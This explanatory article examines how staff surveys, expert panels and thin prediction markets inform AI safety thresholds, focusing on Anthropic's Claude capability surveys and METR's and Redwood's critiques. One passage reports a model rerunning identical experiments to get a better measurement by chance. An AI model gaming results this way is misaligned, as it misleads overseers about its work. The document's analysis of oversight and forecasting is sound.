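# How Much Weight Thinly Traded Forecasts Can Bear in AI Safety Decisions

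## What is a thinly traded forecast, and what does it mean for one to trigger a decision?

A thinly traded forecast is a probability based on few participants or little money. The phrase comes from finance, where a thinly traded share changes hands so rarely that one order can move its price a long way. Such forecasts matter in AI safety because developers and regulators have to make decisions about dangers that have not yet occurred, often with no track record and few people who know the systems well. They can estimate the probability of such a danger from the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, or by averaging the guesses of a dozen experts.

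Organised betting on American elections ran openly in New York from the 1880s to the 1940s (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). The two big venues today are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. According to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), they handle billions of dollars a month together, but roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. The analysis found only dozens of markets about AI, with a combined volume of $25 million.

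### From trades to a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average. That person expects to profit by buying at 30 cents, or by selling at 50 cents or buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event fails to happen. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until nobody disagrees with it strongly enough to put up more money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, interpret this price as the market's probability, assuming that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payoff and not about how widely it varies.

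The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that when risk-neutral traders hold different beliefs, the price only loosely indicates their average belief. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the bounds for the case where every trader stakes all they have. A price *p* is then consistent with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², so at a price of 30 cents the average belief could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

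In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied with a milder assumption, that an extra dollar matters less to a trader the more the trader already has. In their simplest version (logarithmic utility), a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* wants *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts at price *p*. Purchases must equal sales, so these demands sum to zero, which makes the price equal to the average belief weighted by wealth. If two traders with $100 each believe the probability is 10% and a third with $800 believes it is 40%, the price is 34 cents, while the unweighted average belief is 20%. Under other assumptions about attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that price and average belief are usually close between 20 and 80 cents and differ most near zero and $1, and forecasts of catastrophe tend to be near zero.

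### What makes a market thin

A single "market probability" can stand for several different prices. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce Kalshi's order book for a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the figure came out, traders could buy the contract for 32 cents (the best ask) or sell it for 28 cents (the best bid). The last trade was at 28 cents, so Kalshi displayed 28%. Analysts usually take the midpoint of the bid and ask, which was 30%.

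The spread is the 4-cent gap between bid and ask. Depth is the amount on offer at each price, here $33.60 at 32 cents and another $3,336 at 33 cents. People casually use "liquidity" to mean spread, depth, total volume or the number of traders, but these are separate quantities, and a market can be strong on one and weak on another.

Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* tells customers that a low spread generally means many people are trading, but an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, can keep the spread narrow in a market with one trader. The spread also varies with the price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured 600 Polymarket markets and found a median spread of about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents and 18% for contracts under 10 cents, so small probabilities are the least precise relative to their size.

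Markets with similar spreads can differ enormously in depth. In the example on Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook*, the spread is 3 cents, close to that of the inflation contract, but 5,010 contracts are on offer at the best ask of 74 cents. Buying them all would take about $3,700, compared with $33.60 at the best ask in the inflation market. These amounts cover only the orders at the best price, which Dubach found held a median of 14% of the orders across the ten nearest price levels. However deep the market, one small trade can still move a probability taken from the last trade. Buying a single inflation contract for 32 cents plus a 2-cent fee would have moved Kalshi's displayed probability from 28% to 32%.

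News reports usually quote a market's volume, which accumulates from the day the market opens, so it can be large at the end but tiny on the day somebody needs the price. Crane and Strumpf's data on Kalshi's 2024 election markets show $338 million of purchases over a month, with 63% in the last five days and $0.3 million on the first day. Volume can also be inflated by wallets trading with themselves or passing a contract back and forth. Dubach looked for such trades and found a median share of 1%, but 22% in the worst market. As a guide to typical size, Bürgi and colleagues put the median stake on a Kalshi contract at $8,982, after excluding contracts with less than $1,000.

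The number of traders in a market overstates how many opinions shape its price. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, traced 3.1 million wallets on Polymarket and found that 1% of them accounted for 79.2% of all trading. Economists correct for this with an effective number of participants, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each participant's share of the trading. Ten equal traders have an effective number of 10. If one of the ten does 90% of the trading and the others split the rest equally, the effective number is about 1.2. Dubach applied this measure to the wallets that post standing offers and got about 32 for the median market and between two and three for the most concentrated markets.

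A price can be accurate even when a few traders account for most of the volume. Crane and Strumpf argue that a small set of active, profit-seeking traders kept Kalshi's election prices accurate. Traders with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. But traders in those markets could make a lot of money by spotting an error. In a thinly traded market, errors may go uncorrected. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, with larger shifts in markets that had fewer traders and lower volume.

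### Forecasts with no market behind them

Thin forecasts come in four kinds. The first and simplest is a public market with little trading. The second is an internal prediction market, open only to members of one organisation. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe early ones at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens with 20 to 60 traders. The firms had to attract traders by giving them a starting portfolio or matching their deposits. The third is a small expert panel, whose organiser combines the members' estimates into one probability. The fourth is a survey of an organisation's own staff, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used in judging its models.

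As with a thin market, we can ask how different the number from a panel or survey would have been if a few other people had taken part, or if one participant had changed their estimate. Panels and surveys involve no trading, so there is no spread or depth to inspect, and participants lose no money if they are wrong. In a panel of ten with a plain average, a member who moves from 5% to 55% raises the result by five points. In the three-trader market above, the trader with $800 moves the price from 34 to 50 cents by going from 40% to 60%.

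These forecasts differ in how their errors can be corrected. In a public market, an outsider who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it. In an internal market, only colleagues can do this, and they may share the same blind spots. A panel or survey can't be corrected once the answers are in, unless the organiser runs another round.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is a broader measure: the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

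Suppose two forecasters each estimate how likely each of five AI models is to have some dangerous ability, and only model A turns out to have it. The first forecaster knows that about one model in five has the ability and answers 20% every time, while the second examines the models.

| Model | Outcome | Base-rate forecast | Squared gap | Case-by-case forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
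| A | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| D | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| E | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.16** | | **0.04** |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these five cases, because it gives each model a 20% chance of being dangerous and one of the five is. But the forecasts are meant to help a developer decide which models to hold back, and they give no reason to treat model A differently from model E. If the developer holds back any model above 30%, all five are released, including the dangerous one, while lowering the threshold to 15% holds back all five.

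Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are. Brier also scored ten rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, where lower is better, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles the modern score.) *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about forecasting the base rate, which is always reliable but seldom informative.

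The score splits into parts that make the difference exact:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and here it equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The base-rate forecaster has zero calibration error and zero resolution, which leaves only the uncertainty of 0.16. The case-by-case forecaster has a resolution of 0.16 but a calibration error of 0.04, because the event happened in the case given 60% and in none of those given 10%. On this tiny sample, that forecaster is worse calibrated but much more useful. Zhu and Ebert, writing on weather forecasts, note that statistical adjustment can repair poor calibration afterwards but cannot supply missing resolution. The repair needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which a thinly traded forecast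 about a new danger often lacks.

The Brier score is a weak guide when events are rare. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.0100, and one who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. Both scores look very good, even though neither forecaster has identified the dangerous model.

### What a forecast might be asked to do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards, and eight state conditions for halting development. Most of the policies use tests of the model, rather than forecasts, to check whether it has reached a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) favours that approach and argues that demonstrated capabilities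 should inform security and safety policy. But an ability can be demonstrated only once it exists, and safeguards can take months to build, so forecasts are also used to prepare earlier. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, extends extra caution to models "forecasted to reach" its highest level. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission has discussed requiring providers to estimate when future systems may exceed the highest risk tier that their existing models have reached.

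A forecast can serve three purposes here, each requiring different strengths. One is to help set a capability threshold. This calls for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given another, such as how likely an attack would become if a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. People set thresholds rarely and can debate them for months, so there is time to challenge an odd estimate. But an error that survives stays in the rule for every later model.

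Triggering a pause requires more from a forecast. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that a stated action follows when a number crosses a stated level. The forecast therefore needs resolution around that level, which the base-rate forecaster lacks.

The remaining use of a forecast is as a risk estimate that somebody will multiply by a harm and weigh against a benefit. Here it matters most that the estimate is close to the true probability. A panel that ranks ten models in perfect order of danger, but estimates a 1% risk where the true risk is 3%, understates the expected harm by two-thirds.

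Decisions can rely on a forecast to different degrees. Existing policies illustrate three, though they use measurements and internal judgements rather than thinly traded forecasts. In the first, the number is one input among several. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment, with advice from an internal safety group, and may accept risks that remain. In the second, a number prompts a closer look. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment of the model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" on risk-relevant tests. In the third, a number triggers the decision automatically. Magic, a company that builds coding models, committed to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready.

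Whatever a forecast is used for, people can rely on it to different degrees. A risk estimate may be a line in a memo, or it may be enough to block a release, so the same small error can have very different consequences. Suppose the inflation contract were instead about an AI accident, and a rule required action at 30%. The last trade, at 28%, would not trigger the rule, but the bid-ask midpoint would. If the midpoint had been slightly below 30%, a single new bid could have raised it to the threshold without any trade taking place. That bid would take up some people's afternoon if the rule only called for a closer look, but it would stop a training run if the rule were automatic.

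## Which AI safety decisions already rest on the judgement of a few people?

Anthropic has published details of several such decisions about its Claude models. It gives the most detail about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company had to judge whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would call for extra safeguards. Its automated tests could no longer settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

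Anthropic called this capability threshold AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the concern that a model that can do AI research might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to have two safeguards in place. The first was protection against theft of the model, at a standard Opus 4.6 already met. The second was a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

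### The tests run out

Anthropic's tests of whether a model could replace a researcher were informative only while models did badly on them. A model that fails at routine research tasks can't replace a researcher, but one that passes may still lack a necessary skill that the tasks don't measure.

With an experimental set of supporting tools, Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. On a suite of tasks modelled on the company's own research, the model scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. It fell short when writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, passing 66% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence, and that its determination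 rested "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

### How five became none

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months, given better tools. Earlier surveys had gone to the heaviest users of Claude, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. The company explained in a footnote that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but people who have barely used a model can't say much about what it can do.

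Eleven of the 16 answered that replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely with three months of improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five because several had given other answers that seemed to contradict a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

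Asking again is defensible, because people misread survey questions. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the 11 who said "unlikely", some of whom may also have misread the question. Rechecking only the yes answers could only lower the number of them.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold. It expected a model with the ability to get many yes answers, across most or all parts of the company, so it could have reached the same conclusion even if all five yes answers had stood. The survey informed the judgement, which was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the company's safety policy.

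Anthropic openly called the finding more tenuous than for any previous model and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also wrote the safety case that AI R&D-4 would have required. When it released the previous model, it had promised to do this for every more capable one, to avoid depending on difficult and subjective assessments. Because both safeguards were in place whatever the survey found, a wrong answer from it would have done less damage.

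Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, also used the survey. It rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as "very low" because of the limits on what Opus 4.6 can do, and cites the survey with the words "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report is concerned with a more demanding capability than AI R&D-4, which is about doing the job of one junior employee. It considers a model that automates essentially all the research in an important field. If the participants were confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the junior job, their answers would be good evidence that it lacks the larger ability, but how confident they were remains an open question.

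### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this part of the Risk Report in March and April 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the Risk Report's evidence is not enough to establish this.

One of METR's more serious objections concerns the answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Surveying more people would not have helped, since if 160 employees had chosen that option, their estimates could still lie anywhere from 0% to 50%. METR classed the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. It suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

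METR also doubted that the staff could judge the question well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people are calibrated about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do at its best from people who had spent little time with it. On the coding task, for example, the best speedup Opus 4.6 achieved with Anthropic's standard tools was 190-fold, less than half of what it achieved with the experimental tools, so an employee who knew only the standard setup might well have underestimated the model.

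The wording of the survey may have biased the answers too. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable. METR had a similar worry about the follow-up, since an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

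Anthropic counted one of the five employees as a no, although that person never directly gave that answer. The company told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate result was 15 people below 50% after follow-up and one who had not directly answered. In the summary of its original review, METR called this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption.

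METR's remaining objections would apply even to a perfect survey. One is that progress could speed up enormously, which is the danger the rating is about, without any model fully automating the work. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while humans only chose the direction of research. The other is that Anthropic had assumed AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

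METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any of those fields. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the rating without that evidence. Most of the evidence from public use could only come after release, so Anthropic could not have consulted it when deciding whether to release the model.

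Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it allowed the review to appear without redactions, even though it was critical. METR wants to limit the company's power over future reviews to removing sensitive information.

### What 0 out of 16 can show

Even without these problems, 16 answers are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think. Suppose the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff and answered independently. If a share *s* of all such staff would say yes, the chance that all 16 say no is (1 − *s*)^16. This falls to 5% when *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. So a survey with no yes answers is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one in six of the staff saying yes.

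The bound depends heavily on how one counts the disputed answers:

| Way of counting | Yes answers | Share of sample | 95% upper bound on share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 0% | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| Counting that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | 6% | 26% |
| First answers, before any follow-up | 5 of 16 | 31% | 55% |

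The real uncertainty is larger, because Anthropic did not draw the sample at random and colleagues tend to share information and opinions.

None of these percentages is the probability that the model has the ability. The survey would have come out at 0 of 16 whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and a developer would want to treat those two situations very differently. Conversely, 10% of the staff might misread the question or have unusually simple jobs, and so say yes to a model that plainly lacks the ability.

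Turning a count of answers into a probability requires knowing how often staff say yes when a model has the ability and how often they say yes when it doesn't. Anthropic had no such record, because it judged that no Claude model had yet crossed the threshold.

### Mythos Preview: 18 staff and one officer

Anthropic judged its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. By then it had a new policy with a new threshold, which a model would cross if it substituted for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for instance by fitting two years of progress into one.

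Anthropic nevertheless asked its staff again whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Those five make up 28% of respondents, close to the 31% who first said yes or likely for Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic did not contact them to discuss their answers. It published the raw numbers and said it suspected they would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before.

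Publishing the numbers without revising them was an improvement, but Anthropic's conclusion from them is harder to defend. It wrote that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that the useful question is whether the results are inconsistent with the model being one, and he thought they were not. Evidence counts against a possibility only if it would be surprising if that possibility were true. Anthropic has a partial answer. It had said in the Opus 4.6 card that it would expect many yes answers from nearly every part of the company if a model were a drop-in researcher, and five out of 18 is well short of that, although Anthropic had never specified what number would count as "many".

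The survey also mattered less than before. Anthropic says it relied mainly on its own extensive daily use of the model when it decided that the model fell short. The Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement that Mythos Preview "does not seem close" to replacing Anthropic's researchers, after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called this an informed decision but conceded that its basis is inherently difficult to show to outsiders.

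Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to show what its judgement was based on. In one, the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Readers can dispute these specific examples, but they can't learn from them how often the model fails, because Anthropic picked them to illustrate a judgement it had already made.

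One measurement pointed the other way. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single index of capability, and the index had been rising between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one puts the break in the trend. One would expect such an acceleration if AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that AI models had given them no significant help, and attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. This explanation, too, depended on the word of a few people. Anthropic described the interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public because the advances were secret. It gave external reviewers some further detail.

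Anthropic was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It stated that its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

### The fourfold productivity gain

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. Taken at face value, this seems hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was not yet dramatically speeding up research.

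Anthropic replied that personal productivity is not the same as research progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and more ideas do not give them more of it. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

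Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges both numbers. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and the post begins with what "productivity" means. It distinguishes several meanings that give very different numbers:

- **Working faster.** How many times faster would all employees have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI?
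- **More colleagues.** How many times larger would the company have to be? A given number is worth much less here, because ten people can't do a year's work in a tenth of the time.
- **The same work without AI.** How much slower would last week's work have been? The answer can be high simply because people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

The post gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for the true figure on the first meaning. A real fourfold gain of that kind would be alarming, because it would cut the post's median estimate of the time until AI matches humans at AI research from five years to two and a half.

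The author then estimates how working faster affects progress. The model assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how fast people work and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If people work four times as fast with the same computers, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. The author attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, people would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, which is far less than 40 times.

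A lot depends on the exponent for labour, and the author considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Working the same formula through for those values gives:

| Exponent for labour | Overall progress if staff work 4 times faster | Gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7-fold |

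In the bottom row, a true fourfold gain is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. Crossing it would require a fortyfold gain only if the exponent were about 0.25, just outside the author's range. Anthropic may have good reasons for an estimate like that, but it published neither the estimate nor the model behind it.

Redwood Research allows for a more innocent reading, in which the survey mostly captured a vague impression and Anthropic only meant that progress might double by the time staff were reporting a fortyfold gain. Redwood asks the company to say so if that is the case, and to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. Redwood also proposes that a third party run such surveys.

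Redwood and METR differ somewhat on whom to ask. METR wanted a larger sample. Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of productivity means and have thought about it in some detail, even if they are unrepresentative. The choice could matter for results like those of the Opus 4.6 survey, where estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 people answered and only one said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%. A larger sample would reduce the effect of one such answer on the mean, and surveying better-informed people might avoid it altogether.

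### The models since then

Anthropic compared several later models with earlier ones. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5's research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and said the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers. Comparisons like these are sensible and take little work, and benchmarks can support them. But they depend on the original judgement, so if the Responsible Scaling Officer was wrong about Mythos Preview, showing that Opus 4.8 is no more capable gives no reassurance.

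In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The policy gives a twofold speedup as its example of dramatic acceleration, so the estimate is now close enough to that level for a moderate error to matter. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction now that the best task-based tests have saturated. In February the overall rating had been "very low".

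Anthropic has also been looking for better measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites scores from a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system known as Model 2. The scores don't rise steadily, and a score of 62.8% doesn't show how much human research the model could take over.

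METR accepted the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months. Model 2 is for internal use only, so it won't build up a record of public use, and any correction has to come from Anthropic's staff or from outsiders to whom it gives access.

### What the rules ask for

Company policies leave plenty of room for judgements like these. Anthropic's earlier policy required a yes-or-no decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6. Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it explains in the Mythos Preview card that the new policy puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. This approach is suitable when the tests have saturated and the evidence is mixed, but it also makes it harder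 for outsiders to identify the result that would have changed the company's mind.

A company can change its thresholds. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the definitions in the August Risk Report are more detailed than the earlier ones. He accepts that a company may loosen a rule when it has good evidence, but he wants much stronger justification for changes made because a model is about to cross a threshold. He argues that the point of a threshold was to agree in advance on what would happen when a model reached it. If the same small group defines the threshold and estimates how close a model is to it, the group can reach the answer it prefers by adjusting either the definition or the estimate.

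Other rules call for an explicit forecast. OpenAI's clause on future models depends on a forecast that someone at the company has to make. The estimates of future risk tiers that the European Commission has discussed would also be companies' forecasts about their own products. A small group of employees usually knows the most about a company's unreleased models.

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic supported its case for Opus 4.6 with benchmark and task results, the staff survey and rough tracking of how fast its models were improving. It did not use market prices. Magic's commitment to halt development, the automatic rule described earlier, depends on benchmark scores.

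Someone who disagreed with a market price could at least trade against it, but the job of challenging a staff survey falls to outside reviewers. The external review section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to select reviewers, when they work, what access they get and what they should write about. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, had the authority to request such a review for the August report, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz, it had not done so.

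## How does having few participants distort a forecast?

The 16 people whom Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 work for the same company, use the same model and talk to one another. If one of them overlooks something the model can do, several others probably will too, and combining their answers won't remove the mistake. Their answers can therefore contain far less information than those of 16 independent people.

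### Shared errors

Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The error of their plain average then has the variance

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With *k* judges whose errors are independent, the variance would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

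*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For 16 colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, this is 16/8.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 16 judges count as | 160 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 160 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/*r*, however many judges take part. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived bounds of this kind and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A larger survey would have tightened the 17% bound on the share of Anthropic's staff who would say yes, but the errors that all employees share would have remained even if Anthropic had asked every one of them.

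People's errors can be correlated because they see the same evidence, a case that *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses. Suppose two evaluators each run a model on 100 tasks, 80 of which are the same. The correlation between their errors is 0.8, so the average of their results is only as precise as one result from 111 tasks. Someone who knew about the overlap could do slightly better by pooling the 120 distinct tasks.

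Adding a different kind of judge therefore helps more than adding more of the same. One outsider who is as accurate as each colleague but makes independent errors raises the effective number from 1.9 to 2.9, while 144 more colleagues raise it only to 2.0. To get the full gain, the organiser has to give the outsider about a third of the total weight, because a plain average of all 17 people raises the effective number only to 2.1. Choosing the weights well requires an estimate of *r*, which requires a record of the judges' past errors on similar questions.

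The same arithmetic applies to traders. In Dubach's data, the median Polymarket market had an effective number of about 32 wallets posting offers. If the wallet owners' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the owners would count as 1.9 independent judges.

### The cost of moving a price

A market with few traders also has what the economist Robin Hanson calls the thin market problem. Suppose only one person has useful information on a question, and all the other potential traders realise that they have none. An ordinary market can't obtain this person's information, because nobody has a reason to take the other side of the bet (Hanson, 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*).

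Hanson's solution starts from a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters the most on average when they report their honest probability. In Hanson's version, anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. They receive the score for their own report and pay the previous person the score for the old one. The patron who funds the market therefore pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last reports, no matter how many people trade in between.

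The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows to be equivalent to an automated market maker. For a yes-or-no question, the program keeps count of the Yes contracts (*Y*) and No contracts (*N*) it has sold, and calculates a cost function:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

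A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of a Yes contract is e^(*Y*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets. The liquidity parameter, *b*, determines how much money it takes to move the price. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the cost of raising the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ as *b* ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)].

With *b* = $100, moving the price from 50% to 80% costs 100 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about $92. The trader gets about 139 contracts, making a profit of about $47 if the event happens and losing the $92 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 50%, the trader loses about $22 on average.

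Somebody else can expect to earn that same $22 by moving the price back to 50%. This is the entire reward for correcting an error of 30 percentage points, and few experts would spend an afternoon on the question for that amount. Raising *b* to $10,000 makes the mistake cost about $9,200 and the correction worth about $2,200.

Small probabilities are much easier to distort. With *b* = $100, a trader can triple the price from 1% to 3% for $2.04. To push it back, someone who knows that 1% was right has to stake $110 on No contracts and can expect to earn 92 cents. A return of less than 1% might be acceptable on a question that settles the next day, but questions about AI catastrophes can take years.

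### Money tied up for years

An obviously wrong price can persist when traders would earn at least as much by investing elsewhere as by correcting it. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within five years, the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A No contract will pay 97 cents on average at the end, but 76 cents invested elsewhere would grow to the same amount. A trader who knows the true probability therefore won't bet against the event unless No costs less than 76 cents, which means a Yes price above 24%. By the same reasoning, the trader won't buy Yes unless its price is below about 2.4%. At prices between those two, neither bet earns more than investing elsewhere.

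More traders would not help here, since a thousand people who all believed the probability was 3% would leave the price at 20%. One of them might bet against it anyway, hoping to sell the position early, after the price fell, but a thin market may not have a buyer at a reasonable price.

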